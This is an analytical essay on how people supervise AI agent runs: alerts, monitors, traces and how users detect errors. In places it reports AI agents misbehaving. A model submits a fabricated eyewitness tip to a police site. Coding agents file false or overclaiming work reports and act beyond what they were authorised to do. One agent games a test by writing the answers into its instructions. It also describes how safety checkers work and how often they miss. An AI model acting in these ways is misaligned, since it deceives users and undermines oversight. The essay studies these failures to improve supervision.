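Part of the disagreement may be about wording. A developer who glances at the log once and would step in if something looked wrong could truthfully say in a survey that they watch and intervene when needed, and in an interview that they hardly ever monitor a run. The survey answer doesn't measure how much of a run the developer sees.

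Self-reports are also a poor way to compare people. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions in each task. Participants had generally spent longer and run more checks of their own on tasks they rated higher than usual. But people who gave high ratings overall were not reliably more thorough than those who gave low ones. If the same holds for watching, some of the 57% may see less of their runs than people who didn't choose that answer.

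Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their interviewees rarely monitored agents because they gave them small tasks. One said a run usually took a "few dozen seconds to a minute", which leaves little time to watch. But short runs can't be the only reason, because Pu and colleagues logged waits about as short, and most of their interviewees said they often watched. How well the user has specified the task may matter more. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had often settled the plan in advance and could test the result. Pu and colleagues made their tasks vague on purpose, so the agent had to make many choices on the user's behalf, and users had more reason to see what those choices were.

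Money is another possible reason. Most of the developers interviewed in 2025 worked at well-funded technology companies with generous token limits, and cost had little effect on how they supervised agents. In the 2026 survey, only 9% said that cost and usage limits did not affect how they used agents, and 39% often hit a limit before completing a task. Someone who pays for a bad run, or loses the day's allowance to it, has more to gain from catching it early. Neither study tested this directly.

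How easy a display is to read affects whether users watch it and how much they learn from watching. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a study of how people read code as a model produces it, found that participants couldn't follow very fast output and preferred to read it afterwards. When output was too slow, they grew bored, and some moved to another tab while others kept looking at the screen without processing the code. One person interviewed by Pu and colleagues, who had no technical background, couldn't judge what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." Watching the same trace for longer would have made little difference for that person.

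The year between the first interviews and the survey may also have affected how much people watched, since agents and people's experience of them both changed, but the direction is hard to predict. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked the system's work at first and stopped once it was clearly doing a good job. If others do the same, people would watch less as agents improve. Harder and more expensive tasks could make them watch more. The samples differ too much to isolate such a trend, because 12 of the 17 developers in the 2025 study worked at one company, while the survey recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research panel.

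### Runs longer than a few minutes

Waits with a median of about 75 seconds provide little evidence about whether users watch runs that last an hour. The tasks in Pu and colleagues' experiment lasted only about 15 minutes, including the time participants spent writing instructions and examining results.

The percentages are implausible for a longer run. If participants had spent all their remaining time on the agent's page, they would have been there for 65% of a 76-second wait, or about 49 seconds. The same share of an hour is 39 minutes, and few people would sit in front of a progress display for that long, particularly if they could start another agent or do something else.

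One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had runs of intermediate length, 15 to 20 minutes, which were among the longest in the study. This developer liked having the agent's reasoning available but looked only at the plan and the result: "I don't care what it does in between." This is one person's account, and the researchers call for further work on longer and more complex tasks.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) describe a method that could supply better evidence. They recorded the screens of ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot in sessions of up to two hours and 15 minutes, then divided each session into 14 kinds of activity. One of these, "monitoring execution", means visibly attending to the agent while it reads files, edits code or runs commands, and is separate from reviewing its output afterwards. They also counted each time a developer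 stopped the agent. A long session can consist of many short runs, so the study may not include long ones. But applying the same categories to hour-long runs would show whether the people who stop an agent had been watching it beforehand.

For long runs, when a user looks matters more than how long they watch in total. Suppose a user checks the 23-minute pollution run every five minutes, for ten seconds each time. The four looks total 40 seconds, about 3% of the run, and a tab log would show the user as away for the rest. But if the error is plain from the display, the user sees it at minute five, two minutes after it happened, and can save 18 minutes by cancelling. A user who checks every ten minutes sees it at minute ten and can save 13. If errors are equally likely at any moment, the average delay before a user sees one is half the interval between looks. This assumes that every look reveals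 the error, which is optimistic for a display that shows only "Searching the web".

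## Completion notices and unattended runs

A user who checks a run every five minutes mostly wants to know whether it has finished, but may also notice mistakes while checking. A completion notice, sent by phone, email or desktop alert when the run ends, makes this checking unnecessary. It therefore also removes chances for the user to see a reason to cancel.

### What a completion notice changes

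Suppose the user in the congestion-charge example gets no notice and checks every five minutes. They interrupt their other work four times before the report is ready, then find it at minute 25, two minutes after it was finished. With a notice, they can spend the whole 23 minutes in a meeting and still open the report as soon as it is ready, so leaving the run unattended doesn't disrupt their schedule.

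A completion notice does not make the work itself any safer. The user no longer checks at minute five, when they could have seen that the agent had misread the question, and the run is over by the time the notice arrives. They can only reject the report and start again. If the second run also takes 23 minutes, they get an answer about traffic at minute 46. If they had cancelled and restarted at minute five, they would have had it at minute 28.

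Completion notices help people who interrupt other tasks to check on the agent, as some participants in Pu and colleagues' experiment did. But neither the experiment nor the surveys of developers compared waits with and without notices, so they don't show how many checks a notice replaces.

A notice can also leave the user searching for the run that finished. In *See which AI agent terminal is still working in ChromeOS Overview*, Zonca (2026) complains that desktop notifications don't identify the finished agent's window, and offers a script that colours the edge of each window, for example gold while the agent works and green when it is done. The colours help someone running four agents find the finished one, but the edge also turns green when an agent has written a report on the wrong subject.

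Users who come back early sometimes find the agent doing something unexpected that they received no notice about. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Code to find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar, then leaving the computer for a few minutes. Willison returned to see the agent opening browser windows, although the request had not mentioned browser automation. Willison let it continue and "watched in fascination". An alert about the browser would have let Willison stop the run a little earlier, but it might not have changed the decision to let it continue.

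### Notices that arrive in time to stop a run

Mid-run notices differ in what the agent is doing when the user reads them, and therefore in what a stop can save.

| Notice | State of the agent | What a stop can still save |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the user | Waiting for an answer | The remaining work |
| Permission request | Waiting to act | The remaining work and the effects of the action |
| Stall warning | Possibly doing nothing | Time spent waiting for a dead run |
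| Budget warning | Working, unless the limit pauses it | The rest of the time or money |
| Completion notice | Finished | Nothing in the run itself |

An agent sends a question or permission request only when it can't continue alone or isn't allowed to. Stall warnings need only a clock and budget warnings only a counter, and many developers who had stepped in over cost wanted budget warnings. None of these would catch the error in the pollution run, which would require an alert based on what the agent is researching.

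### What sets off an alert

The simplest triggers are fixed conditions, such as ten minutes without a new event, spending above five dollars, or an attempt to delete a file. They are predictable and take little compute, but they can't distinguish a deletion the user requested from one the agent initiated. To tell the two apart, the software needs some judgement about what the user wants.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that uses another model to make this judgement. In auto mode, Claude Code takes most actions without asking the user. It can read files and edit those in the project without a check, but other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a checking model. The model first runs a fast filter that answers yes or no. If the filter flags the action, the model reasons through the same material before deciding.

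When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running without an interface for asking the user, Claude Code ends the process. A single false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't disturb the user.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent listed the branches on a remote server and tried to delete a group of them. Auto mode would block the deletion because the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same check would not stop the pollution run, because reading a study of nitrogen dioxide is harmless. Catching a misread question requires a trigger that compares the agent's searches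 with the subject of the request.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Any trigger based on judgement will sometimes fire when nothing is wrong and sometimes stay silent when something is. Making it more sensitive reduces the missed alarms and increases the false ones. Anthropic measured both rates for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together:

| | Harmless actions flagged | Real unauthorised actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
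|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 actions in the everyday work of Anthropic's employees. The middle column is much less certain because it is based on only 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The direction of the effect is still clear. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many unauthorised actions.

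Because harmless actions are so much more common, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false warnings than real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 checked actions is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the fast filter would flag about nine of the ten dangerous ones and 849 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 90 would be real. With both stages, about eight flags would be real and 40 false, or one in six. A person who received every flag would have good reason to take those from the two-stage check more seriously.

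Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because careful users would also accept 93% if that share of the requests were sensible. But Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying close attention. They come to expect to say yes, and may miss a request they should refuse because it looks like the ones before it.

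Sending more alerts can therefore lead to fewer well-founded stops. For example, users might read alerts carefully 90% of the time when they are rare but only 60% of the time when they are frequent. Users would then carefully read alerts for 75% of dangerous actions if a system caught 83% of them with rare alerts, but for only 56% if it caught 93% with frequent alerts. The reading rates are invented, and the real drop in attention could be smaller or larger, but a designer who counts only the alerts sent would not see it.

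### When an alert should reach the user

When software detects trouble, the best time to notify the user may be later. In *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave 50 people a series of computer tasks and presented smaller tasks either during a main task or between two of them. When interrupted during a main task, people took 3% to 27% longer to finish it, made twice as many errors, and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance than when the smaller tasks came between main tasks. The researchers concluded that holding a message for a few seconds, until the user reaches a natural break, can avoid much of the disruption.

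Outside the laboratory, getting back to work can take much longer. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of Microsoft employees. When an alert drew employees away, they spent an average of nearly 10 minutes on the switch, then another 10 to 15 minutes before returning to focused work on the task they had left. They spent some of that time on other activities they picked up along the way, so not all of it went to remembering where they had left off.

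People sometimes compensate for interruptions by working faster. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people answer a set of emails, some with interruptions and some without. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, the interrupted groups took just over 20 minutes and the others nearly 23. The interrupted groups' work was no worse, but they reported more stress and frustration. None of the three studies involved AI agents, but together they suggest that an alert about an agent can cause the user anything from some extra strain to the loss of a large part of half an hour.

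The expense gives a rough test for whether to send an alert. Let q be the chance that the alert leads to a justified stop, S the time that such a stop saves, and c the time the interruption costs. Sending it is worthwhile when

qS > c.

Suppose q is one in six and c is 20 minutes. An alert at minute five of the pollution run could save 18 minutes of waiting, so its expected benefit is three minutes. That is less than c, so the user would do better without the alert. If the agent is about to delete a branch that would take a colleague eight hours to rebuild, the expected benefit of an alert is 80 minutes, which is more than c. The test counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of the user's work. This overstates the benefit of alerts about slow research, because the user can do other things while waiting.

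Delaying an alert does more harm if the agent keeps working in the meantime. If the agent is waiting for permission, letting the user finish a paragraph first only makes the task take longer. But an agent researching the wrong subject wastes time until the user reads the alert, so a delay of a few seconds hardly matters, but one of ten minutes does.

Some actions must be stopped before a person can respond. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check that runs during the company's own tests of its models. If a model tries aggressively to probe or escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The person can then investigate without rushing to stop the agent.

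### What the user has to reread

When an alert arrives, the user is thinking about something else. Before deciding whether to stop the agent, they need to recall what they asked for, learn what the agent has done or proposes to do, and work out what would be lost. If the alert shows only "Agent needs attention", they have to find all of this in the trace.

Anthropic's checking model sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the model became worse at catching unauthorised behaviour. The company suspects that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's explanations more influence. A version without the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Human readers may respond differently, but they too could start with the request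 and the action side by side.

The user is also well placed to correct the checker's most common mistake. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The user knows what they meant, so they may need only a few seconds to reject the action.

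Deciding whether to cancel a research task can take longer. An alert in the pollution run might read: "You asked about car traffic. The last 12 searches were about nitrogen dioxide." The user might suspect that the agent has drifted off topic, but it might be looking for the traffic counts in those studies. The user would have to open the agent's notes or ask it to find out, which would extend the interruption to several minutes. Pausing the agent during this check would prevent further waste, but it would delay the research if the agent turned out to be on topic.

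### Whether an agent keeps to the user's information

Users who leave a research run depend on the agent to remember what they told it at the start. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* They used no live users and gave agents written profiles with no further input.

The main study covered 272 runs on 24 research tasks, with agents built on five families of models. The researchers compared 110 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task and user background, except for one relevant fact. In one task, a computer science student from Suzhou wanted a two-week backpacking plan for Southeast Asia. The student was male in one version and female in the other.

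AI evaluators then judged whether the agent's search requests and final recommendations suited one version of the fact, the other, both or neither. They read each item twice with the two versions in opposite order, and the researchers discarded a judgement if the readings disagreed. For a pair of reports, the score was

d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2,

where s₁ and s₂ are the values for the first and second user's reports. A report got +1 if its main advice suited only the first user's fact, −1 if it suited only the second's, and 0 if it suited both or neither. A score of 1 therefore means that each report matched its own user, 0 usually means that the fact made no visible difference, and −1 means that the reports were the wrong way round.

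Final reports averaged 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.92), while search requests, scored by averaging over each run, reached only 0.15. Liu and colleagues caution that the two scores don't share a scale, but other results show the same contrast. In 28 pairs, the searches showed no overall difference between the two users and the reports were clear enough to compare. The reports differed in the right direction in 27 of those pairs. When the researchers gave agents two such facts at once, 25 of 29 readable reports reflected both, but none of the 266 search requests did.

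So if someone watching the run sees a list of general-looking searches, that is weak evidence that the agent has forgotten them. The student might see queries about hostels and bus routes that would suit anyone and conclude that the agent had ignored the profile. Cancelling for that reason would probably be a mistake.

Waiting for a draft would give better evidence, but that evidence would come late. In 84 of the 86 runs that included both searching and a saved draft, the agent saved its first draft only after its last search. Stopping the run at that point could avoid some of the writing but none of the research. The drafts were a good guide to the result. Of the 41 drafts that matched the user's fact and were later reworded, 39 led to a final report that still matched it.

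These results favour leaving the agent alone, but only in a narrow respect. The score measures whether the advice leaned towards one fact about the user, so a report with false claims or a missing warning could still get full marks. The evaluators reached a usable judgement for only 63% of the pairs of reports, and few records of human checks survive. The study also didn't compare unattended runs with runs in which a user stayed to help, and it provides little evidence about agents that remember the user accurately but research the wrong question.

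### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The model had seen nobody, but it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields empty.

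Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, describes the run as automated testing. No member of the public had asked for it, so there was no user waiting for a result who might have looked at the screen and been surprised.

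Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune reported that the police found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended behaviour. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for this tip, but the spam label did more to limit its impact than any supervision of the run.

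Сизов (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site, in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, that Anthropic found the problems in a review of model activity it had begun in July. So the discovery did not come from an alert that stopped the run. A completion notice would not have helped, because a submitted form looks like a completed task. An alert for unexpected internet access might not have fired either, because the exercise was meant to involve working on web pages.

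A simple fixed trigger that blocked any form submission to a real website until a person approved it could have worked here. In a test built on invented tasks, almost no submission needs to go through, so false alarms would have done very little harm. Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. That option suits a laboratory better than a customer whose agent has to book a train or file an expense claim. With the fixed trigger, that customer would see a permission request for every form.

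## What a viewer can detect in a trace

A user who opens the trace in time to cancel the run still has to find the error. Traces are long, errors can be small, and the agent's account of its work is sometimes false. In tests with traces and finished work, people have often missed errors while feeling confident that nothing was wrong.

### How much the agent's report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls (such as reading a file or running a command), about 65 for each session that had any. A developer who has been away is more likely to read the agent's last message than 65 log entries, but that message referred to only about one action in eleven. A language model used to reconstruct the types of action from the message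 alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

Some of this omission is harmless, because few people want a line about every file the agent opened. The study also compared the last message with the whole session, so work described in earlier messages could count as missing. But the last message covered about the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a user can't treat an incomplete report as a sign of trouble. Reports also moved closer to the agent's stated plan as its actions departed from that plan, which is when the user most needs to know what the agent did.

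### When the report is false

One developer asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only when challenged that its code discarded every instruction for creating a table, because each one began with a comment. Someone following the run would have seen a real edit and a plausible explanation of it.

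In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). One such claim was enough to count a report, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of the work failed. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated the task's success.

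Yang and colleagues also built a program that uses an AI model to check reports against the log. It scored 93 on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80 when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that problems between developers and agents became less common over time, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. That share was about 23% over the whole study, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer objected to it, so their figures leave out false reports that developers believed.

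### Errors people missed during live runs

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool whose agent can browse the web, write code and handle files. Its display combines a text trace with a live view of the browser and stored screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Only the first study used live runs. Its participants, who were new to the tool, ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again.

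| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 | An item in the agent's log never reached the cart |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll to the appetizer section |
| Compare annual passes with day tickets at an aquarium | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated a child's price it could not find |

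In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart had gained only two. The browser showed the correct number, so the participant could have caught the error by comparing the two halves of the screen.

The aquarium task contained several small traps. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

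Participants did not always act on the problems they noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was "not on the official website" but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The numbers in the table are the combined results of people and agents, so they aren't detection rates. A participant could notice an error and still end up with a wrong answer because the agent couldn't correct it.

### Summaries of a finished run

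In the second study, 12 participants imagined returning to a task the agent had completed and judged whether its answer was right. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand, all with links to annotated screenshots. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order. Participants correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers.
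- **Citation:** a short text that explained the answer and linked parts of the explanation to screenshots. They correctly judged 12 of 23.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the task required, plus a list of the assumptions the agent had made. They correctly judged 15 of 23.

For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The specification also took the longest, averaging 525 seconds per answer compared with about 390 for each of the others.

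Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The risk of this mistake is greater with a flowchart because it leaves out the details of each step. A flowchart of the congestion-charge run could look sensible without showing that the studies are about pollution.

The specification left out the process, so participants lost track of how the agent had reached its answer and turned to the original trace more often than with the other summaries. On average, they ranked the full Magentic-UI trace best of the four displays for checking an answer, but they also liked it least.

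The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Selecting a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer. The counts in the table are again calculated from the published averages.

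| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants' overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% without it, a difference the researchers did not consider meaningful. The gain came entirely from participants' judgments of correct answers. With the new interface, they caught errors faster but did not catch more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

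These results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the difference in speed includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. The checklist itself may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. If the agent falsely reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the researchers marked that requirement with a green tick, as an automated checklist might.

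These participants had a finished answer, several minutes to study it and a direct question about whether it was right. Someone glancing at a live run has none of these advantages, so they may well miss a larger share of errors than 11 in 24.

### Silent and visible errors

An error is visible if it produces a sign of failure, such as an error message or a failed test, and silent if it doesn't, as when wrong code passes the available checks. Dissanayake and colleagues tested both kinds in their eye-tracking experiment. Each of the 36 participants had two short Python tasks with correct code, two with a silent error and two with code that failed a check.

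Participants found and fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success depended heavily on the error. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged classes held back to back. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors they met, while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

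In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required check, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks, their tests or inspection produced evidence that could reveal the error, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. For example, in the billing program, a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero. A participant had to think of trying that case and then see why any other balance was wrong.

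Visible errors were much easier to detect. When the agent's code failed the check, a comment described the problem. The researchers report that participants readily identified it, but they give no success rate to compare with the 39%. Participants also couldn't move on until the check passed, so the design pushed them to deal with the failure.

A visible failure may also make people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect may be much weaker than it looks.

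Participants reviewed delivered code, so the results apply to live viewing only by inference. A live viewer may have only half-written code and no way to run it, which makes silent errors harder to catch. But the trace might show the agent deciding to treat refunds as cancelled charges, and a viewer could question that sentence more easily than the resulting code.

### Easier reading and greater trust

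Better layout helps people find information. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared its own interface for following agents with an existing dashboard. Eight participants answered questions about finished runs that had lasted 19 to 40 minutes, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, so the improvement came from how AgentGUI organised it.

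Answering a question is easier than noticing a problem, because the question identifies what to look for. The quiz also included guidance on where to find the information. In one run, the agent had to improve a set of instructions for answering medical questions. It broke the task's rules by writing the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, then scored 100% on those questions and 42% on new ones. The study measured how well participants looked things up, not whether they would have noticed the rule violation unprompted.

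Reading a trace thoroughly also takes time. Each run came with 14 or 15 questions. At 90 seconds per question, a participant needed more than 20 minutes to answer them all, which is about as long as the shortest runs had taken.

More text can also make readers more certain without making them more accurate. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems of the kind used in law school admissions, with help from an AI model. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the model's reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to click a button to see the answer.

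| Shown to participants | Correct answers out of 10 | Participants' own estimate | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.2 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Summary and answer | 6.1 | 8.1 | 3.8 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.5 | 7.9 | 3.8 |

Seeing either the full reasoning or a summary of it raised people's trust but didn't improve their scores. People who saw the full reasoning did worst but thought they had done about as well as the others. They also used a different model, because the other groups' model doesn't show its full reasoning. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but differences in the models' writing styles may still have affected the result. Comparing the summary with the answer alone avoids this problem, because those two groups used the same model.

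These were logic puzzles, and nobody had to decide whether to stop a run. Still, other experiments found a similar link between trust and poor checking. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read deliberately flawed reasoning. Higher trust was associated with lower error detection, and participants rarely noticed when a step was missing. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers. Those who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of what they alone knew. In the congestion-charge example, only the user knows that the question was about traffic. That knowledge is the best safeguard against the mistake, and a persuasive trace could make the user less likely to apply it.

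### How much a display should show

Designers and users disagree about how much of a trace to show. The argument for showing everything is that any line might reveal a need to step in. A version of Claude Code stopped listing the files the agent was reading unless users turned on a more detailed mode. On the forum Hacker News, a developer called steinnes objected that seeing the files had often helped them know when to interrupt and add context, "saving thousands of tokens". Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that the detailed mode now showed the file names again, with other details available through a keyboard shortcut.

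Others want to hide most of the trace. Tian Pan (2026), in *The Show Your Work UX Trap*, argues that a reasoning trace is debugging output for engineers. In the essay's scenario, a company shows the trace to customers, who end up "arguing with the reasoning instead of the answer". In another comment, bcherny explained that Claude Code hides the model's thinking because "most people don't look at it", and that hiding it also makes the program respond faster. But the few who do look may be the people who cancel failing runs.

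The two sides are partly discussing different things, since Steinnes wants file names, which the software records, while Pan objects to reasoning text, which the model writes. A display could show the names and hide the reasoning. The experiments give some support for this, since reasoning text raised trust without improving judgement. Viewers could still click to read the model's explanation when an action's purpose isn't obvious.

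A summary written during the run is a possible compromise. In *Ask Your Agent to Create a Live Progress Report*, Phoenix describes telling a coding agent to update a report after every command during a long server migration. Each entry contained the command, the reason for it, the result and what had changed. Phoenix could skim the report in five minutes instead of watching a terminal for an hour, and the report included failed attempts that one written at the end might have left out. The agent still writes the entries, so they can be wrong in the same way as other self-reports. Phoenix had one good experience with the method and did not measure how many errors it reveals.

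A third option is to show mainly the agent's assumptions and decisions. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked this, and two used the list to find errors. A user can check an entry such as "assumes the family does not live in Washington State" in seconds, and has better information about it than the agent does. Sidecar took the same approach with its list of decisions.

A complete list of assumptions is difficult to produce. The Magentic-UI researchers wrote their list by hand after the run had ended. An agent that has misread a question may not detect that it has assumed anything, so the most important entry could be missing. Some participants became suspicious when a list was very short, but in ordinary use a short list might just as easily reassure people.

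A list of assumptions with links to the recorded actions seems the most promising of the three options for catching a misread task. It did best in the second Magentic-UI study, although the third study found no improvement in the number of errors caught. The file path is enough to catch an agent working in the wrong folder.

### Troubles that displays reveal or hide

None of these studies compared how often people detect different kinds of trouble during live runs. The table is therefore a judgement based on what participants noticed and missed, and on what the software records.

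| Trouble | Sign a viewer could see | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | No new activity while the timer runs | A status that still reads "working" |
| Loop | The same command or search several times | A count of steps that keeps rising |
| Wrong site or folder | The web address or file path | A display that gives only the number of pages or files |
| Failed command | An error message or failed check | A final report that leaves it out |
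| Misread question | Search terms or a listed assumption | A summary that would fit either question |
| Guessed or missing information | A line in the trace, or nothing at all | A complete-looking answer |
| Silent code error | Nothing, unless someone tries the right case | Passing checks |
| False claim of success | A mismatch between the claim and the result | A reader who sees only the claim |

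The first four problems appear in the software's own records, and a user can usually recognise them without redoing any of the work. They are the best candidates for a cancellation prompted by a display, though the agent may still fix them itself.

The last three are harder to detect because the display may not contain the information that would reveal them. A user has to know the appetizer section exists to notice that the agent skipped it, and has to look at the cart to notice that an item is missing. A longer list of the agent's actions doesn't help much with either, since it shows the pages the agent read and the steps it reported as complete.

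The misread congestion question falls in between. A user who sees "nitrogen dioxide Stockholm" among the searches has enough information to question the run, even without technical knowledge. But they have to read that line, remember that they asked about traffic, and not assume that an agent working so methodically knows what it is doing.

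## Whether visible progress makes people quit sooner or wait longer

A progress display can reveal a mistake, such as an unwanted search for "nitrogen dioxide Stockholm", which gives the user a reason to stop the run. But it also shows how much work the agent is doing, which can make the user more willing to wait. Long before AI agents existed, researchers tested how visible progress affects patience, using travel websites, online surveys and imaginary research budgets. Only some of these experiments let people quit, and none used a display that revealed a mistake.

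### Visible effort on a travel website

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, asked 266 people to look for flights on a mock travel website. Some got their results at once. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a changing list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found. Everyone received the same flights. Those who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 for those who saw only the bar.

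In a second experiment, 118 people each tried two sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site showed the search as it ran, 62% preferred it to the instant site after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion. They argue that people who watch the work think the service is trying harder, feel grateful for it, and value the result more. Telling people about the work had less effect than showing it. Participants who read a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait thought the service had searched 53 sites, compared with 28 for those who watched the search, but they valued the service less. In another experiment, searching 36 sites instead of 3 did not significantly change people's ratings.

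The effect reversed when the result was poor. In the last experiment, 280 people used a mock dating site that found each of them a "perfect match", with a photo that other people had rated as attractive, average or unattractive. These are the average ratings of the service, out of 7, for the instant version and for 15-second waits:

| What people saw | Attractive match | Unattractive match |
|---|---|---|
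| Progress bar and the work | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Progress bar only | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Instant result | 3.3 | 3.2 |

People who watched the site search carefully and then produce a bad match gave it the lowest ratings. With a 30-second wait, their average fell to 2.1.

The experiments resemble agent runs in two ways. The participants did none of the work, and the progress they watched was false, because the mock sites only played an animation. But no wait was longer than a minute, and on the travel site the benefit of showing the work began to shrink after 30 seconds. The experiments also didn't measure quitting, since participants gave their ratings and preferences after the wait was over. The results therefore show that visible effort can make a wait more acceptable, but not that it would keep someone from cancelling a run they knew was failing.

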